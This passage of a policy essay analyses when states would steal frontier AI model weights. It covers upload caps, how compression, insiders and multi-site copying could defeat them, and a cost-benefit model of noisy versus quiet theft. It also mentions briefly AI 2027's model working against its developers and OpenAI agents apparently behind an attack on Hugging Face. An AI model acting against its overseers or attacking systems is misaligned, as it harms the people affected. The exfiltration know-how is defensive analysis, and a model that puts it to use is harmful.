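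The story and its supplement also give different sizes for the file. It is 3 TB in the theft scene, but the supplement puts a frontier model at 8 TB in December 2026 and 10 TB in April 2027. This makes little difference to the plot, because at the assumed speeds each of the 25 parts would take about six minutes to copy instead of two.

### Why does China steal only once?

Some readers doubted that a determined intelligence service would succeed once and then stop. In an online discussion, one called it naive to think that China could steal the weights only once or twice, especially as it could also distil the models. One author agreed that a later theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was very plausible and said that whether to include one had been a toss-up.

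The author gave two main reasons for including only one theft. OpenBrain, with the government's help, could quickly and easily make another theft harder, forcing the thieves to prepare for longer. And through 2027 China would be only two or three months behind, so a second theft would gain it too little to justify the extra effort.

The second reason looks weak by itself, because a quick second theft would be extremely valuable. In August, OpenBrain's algorithmic research is running at 25 times its normal speed, so a two-month gap contains about 50 months of progress at the old pace. In the story, both governments also worry that small differences in AI could soon become critical military ones.

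This reason is much stronger when combined with the first. After the theft, OpenBrain limits the data that can leave its data centres, so copying Agent-3 would take more than three months. If DeepCent is two to three months behind, it will have built a model about as good by the time the copy is complete, and China would have risked another crisis for a model it no longer needed. American intelligence agencies in the story are also confident they would see preparations for such a large operation.

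The argument therefore depends on copying being slow. A reader who had commented on the scenario before its release later doubted this, because models seemed to be getting smaller, with more of their ability coming from later training, and thieves might be able to compress them further than the scenario assumed. The reader guessed that China would steal the results of that later training again, and probably a full set of weights as well, but thought a single theft was still possible. The disagreement is fairly small, because the story has only three main models before OpenBrain's security becomes very good in December 2027, so even a second theft would give China two of the three.

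Distillation couldn't have replaced the theft of Agent-2, because OpenBrain doesn't release that model. But in July OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Agent-3, which DeepCent could presumably try to distil. The same reader thought the supplement should have included this possibility, but expected it to make only a moderate difference, because a developer that could keep its research secrets safe could probably also stop this kind of copying.

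If China had expected to steal Agent-3 by the same route, it would also have had more reason to copy Agent-2 quietly in February.

### Theft without a discovery scene

Other well-known writing on stolen weights covers whether anyone notices in much less detail. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner describes the theft he fears most, in which China or another adversary takes the weights of an AI that can do AI research just before such systems begin to improve very rapidly. In this scenario, China could immediately use the model to develop better ones, and any American lead would vanish.

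Aschenbrenner expects intelligence agencies to "pay any cost" to get into AI companies once they understand what is at stake, and he mentions special operations teams as well as spies and hackers. A government with that attitude would presumably accept detection, but he doesn't discuss whether it would expect to be noticed, and his argument doesn't depend on it. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed China was already getting "nightly downloads" of American AI companies' research and code. That would be a quiet operation with standing access rather than a smash-and-grab.

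In Aschenbrenner's account, the theft leads to a race. Both countries hurry towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything), and the United States loses the time it needed to make its systems safe. But the Americans will speed up in response to a theft only if they know about it, or at least see China catching up. If they noticed neither, they might continue at a careful pace in the false belief that they were a year ahead. Aschenbrenner leaves out this step, which matters to the thief because a noticed theft prompts the victim to hurry, and that reduces the advantage the thief gets from the model.

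*AI 2027* describes a later effect of the theft. In the autumn, researchers at OpenBrain find signs that their newest model is working against them and ask the company to stop using it. Others object that DeepCent is only two months behind. The theft is one reason the gap is so small, so it still makes the company less willing to pause, even though the immediate crisis passed long ago.

The two accounts agree about the danger of a narrow lead, but they aren't independent, since Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both used to work at OpenAI. An article in Lawfare argued that Aschenbrenner's claim that human-level AI is imminent rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. If he is wrong, stolen weights would still be useful, but much less likely to decide a contest between great powers.

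Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, focus more on sabotage than on theft. They argue that a country trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to disable its projects, and that this threat could deter everyone from trying. Their diagram of how such a conflict might escalate places the theft of model weights among the covert acts, below overt sabotage.

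This placement suggests that the thief tries to stay hidden and that the theft provokes less of a reaction than an open attack would. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the theft leads straight to attempted sabotage and military movements. Both could be right if the reaction depends more on whether the victim finds out than on what the thief takes. A government that notices a theft is under pressure to respond, and may do so with the kind of attack that Hendrycks and colleagues place higher on the scale.

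### What can a scenario show?

Writing a scenario month by month makes it harder to leave out awkward steps. *AI 2027* had to cover who would notice the theft, what China would do with the model and why it wouldn't simply steal the next one. The scenario says that this kind of detail helped reveal overlooked questions. The detail also lets readers find the weak points, such as the lack of an explanation for why nobody stopped the transfer.

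A story can also show that a set of assumptions is consistent. In this one, China can expect to be caught, suffer a serious response and still be better off for several months. That is enough to refute the claim that no rational government would ever steal weights openly.

AI 2027 provides very little evidence about how likely such a theft is. Suppose the February scene depends on five things: China waits for Agent-2, an insider is in place, the copying finishes in time, the alarm comes the same morning, and the President orders cyberattacks. If each had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 17%. These figures are invented, but they show how added detail can make a story more convincing but less probable. The blogger Scott Alexander also rewrote the text to make it more engaging, which helps people remember a scene but doesn't make the forecast more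 accurate.

The dates deserve similar caution. AI 2027 says it aims for predictive accuracy, but 2027 was only its authors' single most likely year for human-level AI, and their median estimates were later. In July 2025 they moved their median date for one important milestone, an AI that can do all the coding of the best human engineers, a year and a half later. If February 2027 passes without a theft, that will therefore be only weak evidence that their account of the incentives was wrong.

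Exercises with live players can test some of the reactions that scenario authors have to invent. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 of them. RAND runs a larger series called "Day After AGI", in which participants face a sudden national security crisis caused by advanced AI. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). According to Girven, the team ran 52 two-hour sessions over about a year, using nine scenarios. The sessions took more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which works out to roughly 13 people per session.

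This format is better suited to studying how the victim would respond than how the thief would decide. The players advise Washington after a crisis has begun, so their choices could show whether experienced officials would respond to stolen weights with sanctions, cyberattacks or an offer to talk. The organisers would need a second team, playing the other government, to study how much the risk of being noticed affects a thief's decisions. That team would have to choose between a slow theft and a fast one, and lose something if it were caught. Even then, the results would mostly show what American experts believe Beijing would do.

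## What can a defender do against a thief who does not mind being seen?

A thief who wants to stay hidden may give up once an alarm goes off, but one who expected to be noticed will keep copying. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an attacker can take the whole model in one operation, it doesn't matter whether he is caught, because the weights are gone before anyone can respond.

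The defender therefore has to detect the theft, decide what to do and cut the connection before the copying ends.

### How fast can a developer react?

Cutting off an intruder can be much quicker than noticing one. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had got unauthorised access to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it. OpenAI took about a week to identify its own agents as the likely source of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody took weights in the Anthropic case, and a transfer of several terabytes should be easier to spot than a misused account. But at 1 GB per second, a thief could copy 5.4 TB in 90 minutes.

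Staff may also hesitate to disconnect the servers that run a model if the alarm could be false, because doing so cuts off its customers. A developer can reduce this delay by deciding beforehand who may give the order. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends an established response procedure, rapid withdrawal of access, and limits on outgoing data.

### Slowing the copy down

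Limiting outgoing data as a defence relies on the weights being large. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) sets out the idea. If the only cable out of a data centre can carry at most a fixed amount per day, even an intruder who controls every computer inside can't send more than that over the network.

If a developer wants copying of its 10 TB model to take at least 90 days, it has to cap the transfer rate at about 111 GB a day, or 1.3 MB per second. Without the cap, a thief copying at 1 GB per second would finish in under three hours.

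| Time until someone cuts the connection | Copied at 1 GB per second | Copied at 1.3 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 5.4 TB (54%) | 7 GB (0.07%) |
| 1 day | All of it | 111 GB (1%) |
| 1 week | All of it | 0.8 TB (8%) |
| 30 days | All of it | 3.3 TB (33%) |

Under the cap, a smash-and-grab fails even if the defenders take a week to react, because the thief has to stay connected for three months. He therefore needs to avoid detection after all. He can't use the cable's full capacity, because that would block the customers' traffic. One reader of Rinberg and colleagues' post suggested that somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours.

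The cap still depends on someone noticing the slow theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model in which the defender has the same chance p of detecting the theft each day. A theft that takes T days then succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 5%, a 90-day theft succeeds about 1% of the time.

That 5% may be optimistic. Spies in Mandiant's 2025 investigations typically went undetected for 122 days. If half of all intruders last that long, p is only about 0.6%, and a 90-day theft would succeed about 60% of the time. A steady flow of data through a metered exit should be easier to find than an ordinary spy, but only if someone checks the readings.

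### Smaller copies

Compression is probably the most serious technical objection. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs efficiently, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights by a reported factor of 16 and lost only 1.6% in accuracy on a general knowledge test. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training.

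The table applies different amounts of compression to the 90-day cap, with a 5% daily chance of detection.

| Compression | Time to copy | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 1% |
| 4 times | 22½ days | 32% |
| 16 times | 5½ days | 75% |
| 100 times | 22 hours | 95% |

The paper says compression of up to 100 times is possible, but the evidence for that is much weaker. It comes mainly from measuring how closely the compressed weights of a larger model matched the originals, not from testing how well the repaired model worked. Even the 16-fold result comes from a model far smaller than a frontier one. The measurements suggest that larger models compress better, which would help the thief.

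A developer could respond by lowering the cap on outgoing data. For a theft to still take 90 days if the thief compressed the weights 16-fold, the cap would have to be about 80 kilobytes per second, or 7 GB a day. Greenblatt also suggests regularly rearranging the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces copied on different days don't fit together.

Some valuable files are too small for a cap to protect. An adapter, a set of extra weights that specialises an existing model, might be only 100 MB. A cap may also do nothing against a spy who collects algorithmic insights.

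### Customers need bandwidth too

A developer can't set the cap below what its customers need. Rinberg and colleagues guess that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day. If all of it left through one exit capped at 1 TB a day, a thief who used the whole allowance could take a 10 TB model in ten days. Their figures are rough, and a reader separately estimated the traffic at 1 to 10 TB per data centre per day.

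The answers can be compressed as well. A developer can keep a weaker model outside the protected area and send only the information this model needs to reconstruct the stronger model's answer. In tests on real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to about a tenth of its size without losing anything. One terabyte of daily traffic would then shrink to about 100 GB, which fits under the 111 GB cap but leaves little room for busy days. A more extreme method, in which the weaker model sends the stronger one yes-or-no questions, compresses answers much further but often fails to recover the correct answer. Pictures, speech and video would need far more bandwidth than text.

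A cap is therefore easier to apply to an unreleased model that only the developer's staff and research systems use. A single noisy theft also makes the most sense to a thief when the target is that kind of model.

### Drives and insiders

Limiting uploads from a data centre doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so Greenblatt's version of the proposal also needs a building with one entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups and watch one another. He gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply preventing theft by anyone who couldn't get past the data centre's physical security. He thought there was a 60% chance that upload limits would at least be a useful line of defence. He isn't a security expert and called the proposal promising but uncertain.

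An insider with administrator access might also raise the cap, or copy the weights to a machine that has none. Developers also keep weights in more than one place. Anthropic offers its main models through three other companies' cloud services as well as its own. If ten sites each allowed 1.3 MB per second, a thief with access to all of them could take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in nine days.

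The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate spies, including any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. That protection also matters against a state, which could recruit an employee of a cloud provider instead of one at the developer.

An intruder might also leave the weights where they are and secretly run the model on the developer's own computers. Greenblatt considers this less bad than losing the weights, since the developer can end it once someone notices.

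### What developers and standards provide for

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary" limits on outgoing data in May 2025. The company eventually expected to set them low enough that an attacker would find it very hard to copy the weights before being detected. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said the limits made the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It also required a second employee to approve access to the weights. But Anthropic gives no figure for the limits in the report, and says these protections are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new zero-day attacks.

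Anthropic became somewhat more optimistic about isolation during the year. In May, Anthropic (2026) doubted in its safety roadmap that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototype work had not focused on matching physical security, and the company added a separate goal for that.

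The same update describes a system for checking that outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) says the system is mainly meant to detect tampering with a model. Similar checks could also help find stolen data hidden in ordinary answers.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that programs reach the weights only through a narrow interface, which is defended against exfiltration. RAND includes copy-resistant interfaces from the third of its five security levels upwards, reasoning that most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the whole file.

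The fullest plan for the highest level, SL5, is the draft by Thiergart and colleagues. It keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", separate areas inside a network with no outside connections. Hardware restricts how fast data can leave an enclave, which is meant to prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

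The draft leaves each developer to set its own cap. It says a cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and requires other controls if it isn't. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though the draft says contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

### What detection gives after a successful theft

Even if the thief finishes copying the model, the defender knows about the theft, which a quiet thief would have hidden. Investigators can then look for the route the thief used, repair the flaws and find any insider who helped. That won't recover the stolen model, but it makes the next one harder to steal. If the state used the same tools elsewhere, other victims may find them too.

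AI may be making it easier to replace some hacking tools after they are detected. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI-assisted system automatically rebuilt and redeployed its tools when security products detected them. But exploitable flaws and human agents are the hardest things for a thief to get, and rewriting a program doesn't reopen a patched flaw or replace an arrested agent.

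The developer can also warn its competitors, who may have the same flaws or employ people the same intelligence service has approached. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that the duty to report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act begins only when a company knows about them, so a company does not have to report a theft it never detects.

Forensic watermarks, marks hidden in the weights, could help identify a stolen copy later. Brown and colleagues found them cheap and reasonably hard to remove, and considered them the most promising of the three defences they studied. Watermarks help if the copy leaks or investigators obtain it, but not if a state keeps the model on a closed network.

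The defender's most useful gain may be time to prepare while the thief assembles the chips and software to run the model well. If the model is good at finding software flaws, its developer can use its own copy to find flaws in important systems and get them fixed before the thief can exploit them. RAND says planning for harm after a theft is important but does not cover it in its report.

### Is it realistic to protect weights from a state?

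Some security specialists think full protection is out of reach. In an online discussion, a critic with experience of formal security work argued that nobody could reasonably expect to protect a file in regular use from a top-priority state operation for two years, and that companies would never accept the necessary isolation. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 policy change, cites RAND's judgement that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo accepts the scale of the problem but proposes a national effort to solve it.

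Anthropic's plans for isolated systems are some evidence that companies will accept more isolation than the critic expected, although they are still only plans. He may well be right about the two years, but a defence that would fail within that time can still be worth having, because models lose their lead much faster. Open-weight models are only about four months behind, so a thief who took 90 days from a model's release to copy it would have about one month's advantage left.

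This argument is weaker for an unreleased model with no close rival, because the model might still be valuable a year later. The developer would then need a longer delay or a better chance of catching the thief.

A later review of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* on the forum LessWrong concludes that preventing theft is probably worthwhile, but acknowledges the argument that strong security could make an AI race feel safer to join. A government confident that rivals couldn't steal its models might be less willing to agree to a pause. That is a reason to think carefully about what to do with secure models, but it would be reckless to leave the weights easy to steal in the hope of encouraging a pause.

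## When would a state accept being caught stealing frontier weights?

Better defences lower a theft's chance of success, but a government thinking of stealing weights also has to weigh what the model is worth against what exposure would cost. It can steal noisily now or quietly over a longer period. The noisy theft is the better choice if:

p(noisy) × B − D > p(quiet) × B × 2^(−t/h)

- p(noisy) and p(quiet) are the chances that each kind of theft succeeds.
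- B is what the weights are worth to the thief today, beyond what it could do with the best model it can get without stealing.
- D is the cost of exposure, including punishment and the loss of access, tools and sources.
- t is how much longer the quiet theft takes.
- h is the time in which the weights lose half their value.

The thief incurs D even if the noisy theft fails. Nobody outside the thief's government can measure most of these quantities, so the inequality can't predict a theft, but it shows which facts would make a noisy one more attractive.

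### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a noisy theft has a 50% chance of success, while a quiet one has a 60% chance but takes six months longer.

If the weights lose half their value every four months, they retain about 35% of it (2^(−1.5)) after six months. The quiet theft is then worth 0.6 × 0.35B, or about 0.21B. The noisy theft is worth 0.5B − D, so it is the better choice as long as D is below about 29% of B.

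| Time for the value to halve (h) | Expected value of the quiet theft | The noisy theft wins if D is below |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.21B | 29% of B |
| 8 months | 0.36B | 14% of B |
| 12 months | 0.42B | 8% of B |
| 24 months | 0.50B | Never wins |

At 24 months the quiet theft is worth slightly more than 0.5B, so the noisy theft is the worse choice even if exposure carries no penalty. The break-even point is about 23 months.

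The example favors quiet theft by assuming that it is never detected. If every failed quiet theft were also exposed and incurred the same D, the limit in the four-month case would rise from 29% to about 48% of B. Noisy theft would still be the worse choice at 24 months.

A stolen model's hacking skill may lose much of its value quickly. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, describes an American developer's finding from September that the newest open-weight model from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) could build complete cyber exploits by itself about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. A government that stole Mythos Preview for this purpose would have had only about five months' lead over the free alternative. But this is one developer's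 comparison of one skill, and a model that speeds up AI research might keep its value for longer.

The formula also assumes that the delay comes from slow copying, which leaves the thief with an old model. A spy who instead waits six months and then copies the newest model only has to do without a stolen model in the meantime.

### Repeated quiet thefts

A quiet thief who succeeds may be able to steal the next model too. Suppose he tries to copy one model every six months, with a 0.6 chance of success each time, and loses his access if he fails. Each copy is worth 0.35B when he gets it, as in the four-month case above.

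| Quiet thefts planned | Expected value | The noisy theft wins if D is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21B | 29% of B |
| 2 | 0.34B | 16% of B |
| 3 | 0.42B | 8% of B |
| 6 | 0.51B | Never wins |

Six planned thefts over three years therefore reverse the original result, even though the model ages as quickly as before. The reversal is fragile, however. If the thief counts each later copy as worth 10% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only about 0.46B, and the noisy theft wins if D is below about 4% of B. (D must now leave out the lost chance of later thefts, since the other side already counts it.)

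A state that is about to lose its access has no later thefts to protect by staying hidden, so the first row applies again. It might therefore copy models quietly for years and accept detection when it steals the last one.

### Five conditions

Dividing both sides by B gives a limit on how much exposure the thief will accept:

D/B < p(noisy) − p(quiet) × 2^(−t/h)

**A large and urgent gain** makes a noisy theft more worthwhile. The right side can never be greater than p(noisy), so in the example a noisy theft makes no sense if the harm from exposure is more than half the value of the weights. Urgency shortens h, and could come from competition between AI developers or from an operation a few weeks away.

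**A closing opportunity** lowers p(quiet). In the 24-month case, suppose the victim is about to move its models to an isolated network, and waiting would reduce the quiet theft's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3. The noisy theft, which could never be the better choice before, now is if D is below about 25% of B, even though the model ages slowly.

The state also needs enough chips to run the model. If it could use only a fifth of the model's potential, B would shrink to a fifth while D stayed the same, and the 29% limit would fall to about 6% of the model's full value.

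**Weak or exhausted penalties** keep D low, because only additional punishment counts.

The last condition is that the state has **no adequate substitute**, because B measures only the improvement over what the state could get anyway. If a free model can do 80% of the job, a stolen one adds only the remaining 20%.

A state doesn't need to meet every condition fully, but no amount of indifference to sanctions makes up for a B near zero.

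### China

China has the strongest reasons to want a frontier model. Its latest five-year plan lists AI as the top "frontier technology", according to *Red Lines*, Remler's 2026 report for the Washington think tank CNAS. Remler counts seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, so China also has the engineers to use stolen weights.

The new American limits on renting chips abroad could make a stolen model more valuable. The analyst Kyle Chan told VOA that the limits would mainly affect pretraining, the compute-heavy training that gives a model its basic abilities. A stolen model has already been pretrained. Chan also expects the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term.

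Running a stolen model also takes chips, but China has far more than the minimum needed. Limits on computing power also affect some Chinese developers more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, said that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its processors. He called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can support long training runs. If it can, China should have less reason to steal weights.

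China has good substitutes for released American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation "the core" of the accused companies' development strategy. The Business Times reports that Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in late November, and the company says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models about three or four times its size. Neither distillation nor free models would give China an unreleased American model.

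The penalties are the hardest part to judge. China has much more trade to lose than Russia or North Korea, but Washington has repeatedly chosen not to impose its heaviest penalties for hacking. It is also using some of its milder penalties for other reasons. Z.AI was already on the Entity List when it released the model that matched Mythos Preview. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reports that in November the Commerce Department added the subsidiary and six other businesses to the list over the risk that they would divert chips. Alibaba denies that its subsidiary diverted any. The threat of listing is unlikely to deter a company that is already listed, though its government may fear wider trade measures.

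China probably also has the best options for stealing weights undetected, given its record of long-running intrusions. On balance, it seems likely to prefer a hidden theft. It would most plausibly accept being caught if it were about to lose the access it needed to steal an unreleased model that was unusually good at AI research.

### Russia

Diplomatic penalties probably deter Russia much less than China, because Russia is already under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine. It also has an immediate use for a model that is good at hacking. But it probably has far fewer advanced chips than China, and a much weaker AI industry to build on a stolen model. A few dozen chips would be enough for a small team of hackers, though not for a national research programme.

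Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said after its first meeting that Russia, Iran and North Korea all had significant technical capabilities in AI. He gave no figures and was arguing that America needed to stay ahead of these countries, so his claim isn't strong evidence that Russia could make full use of a stolen model.

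Russia can also download Chinese models for free. The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing the safeguards from Z.AI's model takes only a few thousand dollars of computing power. Getting caught stealing an American model is therefore worthwhile mainly if that model can do something the free ones can't, and Russia needs that capability for an operation in the next few weeks.

### North Korea

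North Korea has the least to fear from being caught, but it would probably also gain the least from the weights because sanctions make it hard to buy advanced chips in large numbers. It could try to rent computers under false names, but it would then have to trust a foreign company with the stolen file.

Free models may be good enough for North Korea's hackers. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the House committee cites, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committee doesn't blame North Korea for these attacks, but they suggest what hackers can already do to banks without stealing a model.

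North Korea might instead steal weights to sell them. The buyer would be paying for something that a free model may match within months, and would risk sharing the blame for the theft. A team that can rob large cryptocurrency exchanges would make more money doing that. If North Korea did steal weights, it would probably do so openly, but it seems the least likely of the three countries to try.

The ratings below are judgements about incentives, not forecasts.

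| Condition | China | Russia | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and urgent gain | Possible, especially from an unreleased model | Mainly for hacking and war | Small, unless it has a buyer |
| Closing opportunity | Unknown, depends on hidden access | Unknown | Unknown |
| Enough chips | Yes, though supply is tight | Probably enough for limited use | Doubtful beyond a small scale |
| Weak or exhausted penalties | Partly | Mostly | Almost entirely |
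| No adequate substitute | Only for unreleased models | Rarely | Rarely |

### Would a capable state simply stay hidden?

A service that can steal weights quietly has little reason to do it noisily when p(quiet) is high and the delay is short. The case for noisy theft weakens further if developers limit how fast data can leave, because this hurts a fast theft most. If p(noisy) fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in the four-month case while p(quiet) stayed at 0.6, noisy theft could never be the better choice.

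But even a very good intelligence service can lose control of when the victim notices. If a developer finds the intruders while they are still preparing a slow copy, they can no longer finish quietly, and most of the consequences of exposure are already certain. Grabbing what they can may then add almost nothing to D. A noisy theft seems more likely to start as a quiet one that failed than as a plan approved at the outset. The Barracuda case is a partial precedent. The spies there sped up after they were discovered, but they were trying to keep their access to existing victims, not to take one large file.

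### Could a theft lead to sabotage or war?

This objection concerns rare but enormous losses. In the four-month case, the limit on D is 29% of B. If ordinary penalties and lost access amount to 10% of B, and a military conflict would mean losses of ten times B, then a 2% chance that the theft causes a conflict would bring the expected loss to 30% of B, enough to rule out the noisy option. A cautious leader might refuse even when the average outcome looks good.

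Hacking has rarely provoked a violent response, but past thefts didn't involve something the victim thought might decide a contest between great powers. The objection becomes stronger as B rises, because the victim might be most willing to retaliate over the model a rival most wants to steal. Quiet theft carries part of the same risk, because the victim may discover it later.

A state that already expects a war should give this objection less weight, because it thinks war is likely even without the theft. The theft might still make the war start sooner.

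### Do leaders know what the weights are worth?

Leaders may not know how much a state would gain from stealing a model. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, and the official who proposes stealing it has an incentive to exaggerate its value. Leaders who underestimate the benefit will leave a valuable model alone, while those who overestimate it may accept a scandal for weights that soon become obsolete. This uncertainty makes theft harder to predict, but not necessarily less likely.

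Beijing clearly sees AI models in general as a source of leverage. According to ChinaTalk, China's catalogue of controlled technologies has recently covered mostly processing and manufacturing methods for rare earths, magnets and batteries, which other countries depend on. In October, China proposed additions, some of them for AI models, including 14 export bans and 26 items that would need a licence. These proposals don't show that officials could estimate the value of a particular American model.

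The uncertainty also gives a state a reason to spy quietly first. A source who can read a developer's internal tests could tell its leaders whether the model is worth a crisis.

### What has Washington said it would do?

The United States made several general promises in 2026 to protect AI companies and punish hackers, but none of the public documents described here commits it to a particular response if a state steals a model's weights.

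The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) makes the broadest threat. It promises to use "all instruments of national power" to make aggression less worthwhile and to "impose consequences" on those who act against the United States, which could mean anything from a public statement to a counterattack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier government policy.

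In April the White House's science office issued a memo on distillation. The Next Web reports that the memo told departments to share intelligence with developers and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but that officials announced no sanctions or other enforcement. The executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. It tells prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI for hacking, a group that does not necessarily include those who hack AI developers.

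Three days later President Trump signed *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a White House memorandum that comes closer to the problem. It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, or until 3 October, to form partnerships with willing companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The help may include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, staff vetting and better physical security for data centres. These measures would make a theft harder, but the public text doesn't cover how the government would respond to one. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which might cover the response.

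Congress has considered more specific penalties for what its bills call "model extraction attacks". In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to none, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

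The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), which four senators from both parties introduced in August, would go further. It would require the government to put the attackers it identifies on the Entity List and block their property in the United States. Its definition of an attack covers getting round technical controls to extract a closed model's abilities and "replicate" them, so it might cover stolen weights as well as distillation. The president could waive the penalties by certifying that this was in the national interest, and might well do so during trade talks. An intelligence service also has little property in the United States to block.

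Clayton's Super Intelligence Force has set up committees on reporting and response and on law enforcement and accountability, but the report of its first meeting doesn't detail what they would do. Allied governments don't seem to have a well-developed joint approach either. Remler described allied coordination on Chinese AI as "limited and ad hoc" in June. The June memorandum required the State Department to prepare a strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI.

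IAPS wants the White House to state publicly which legal powers it would use against distillers. A similar statement about stolen weights would raise D if the thief believed it. American pressure on China seems to have worked best in 2015, when it was similarly specific. But a government can punish only the thefts it discovers, so a credible threat might persuade a capable thief to be more careful rather than give up.
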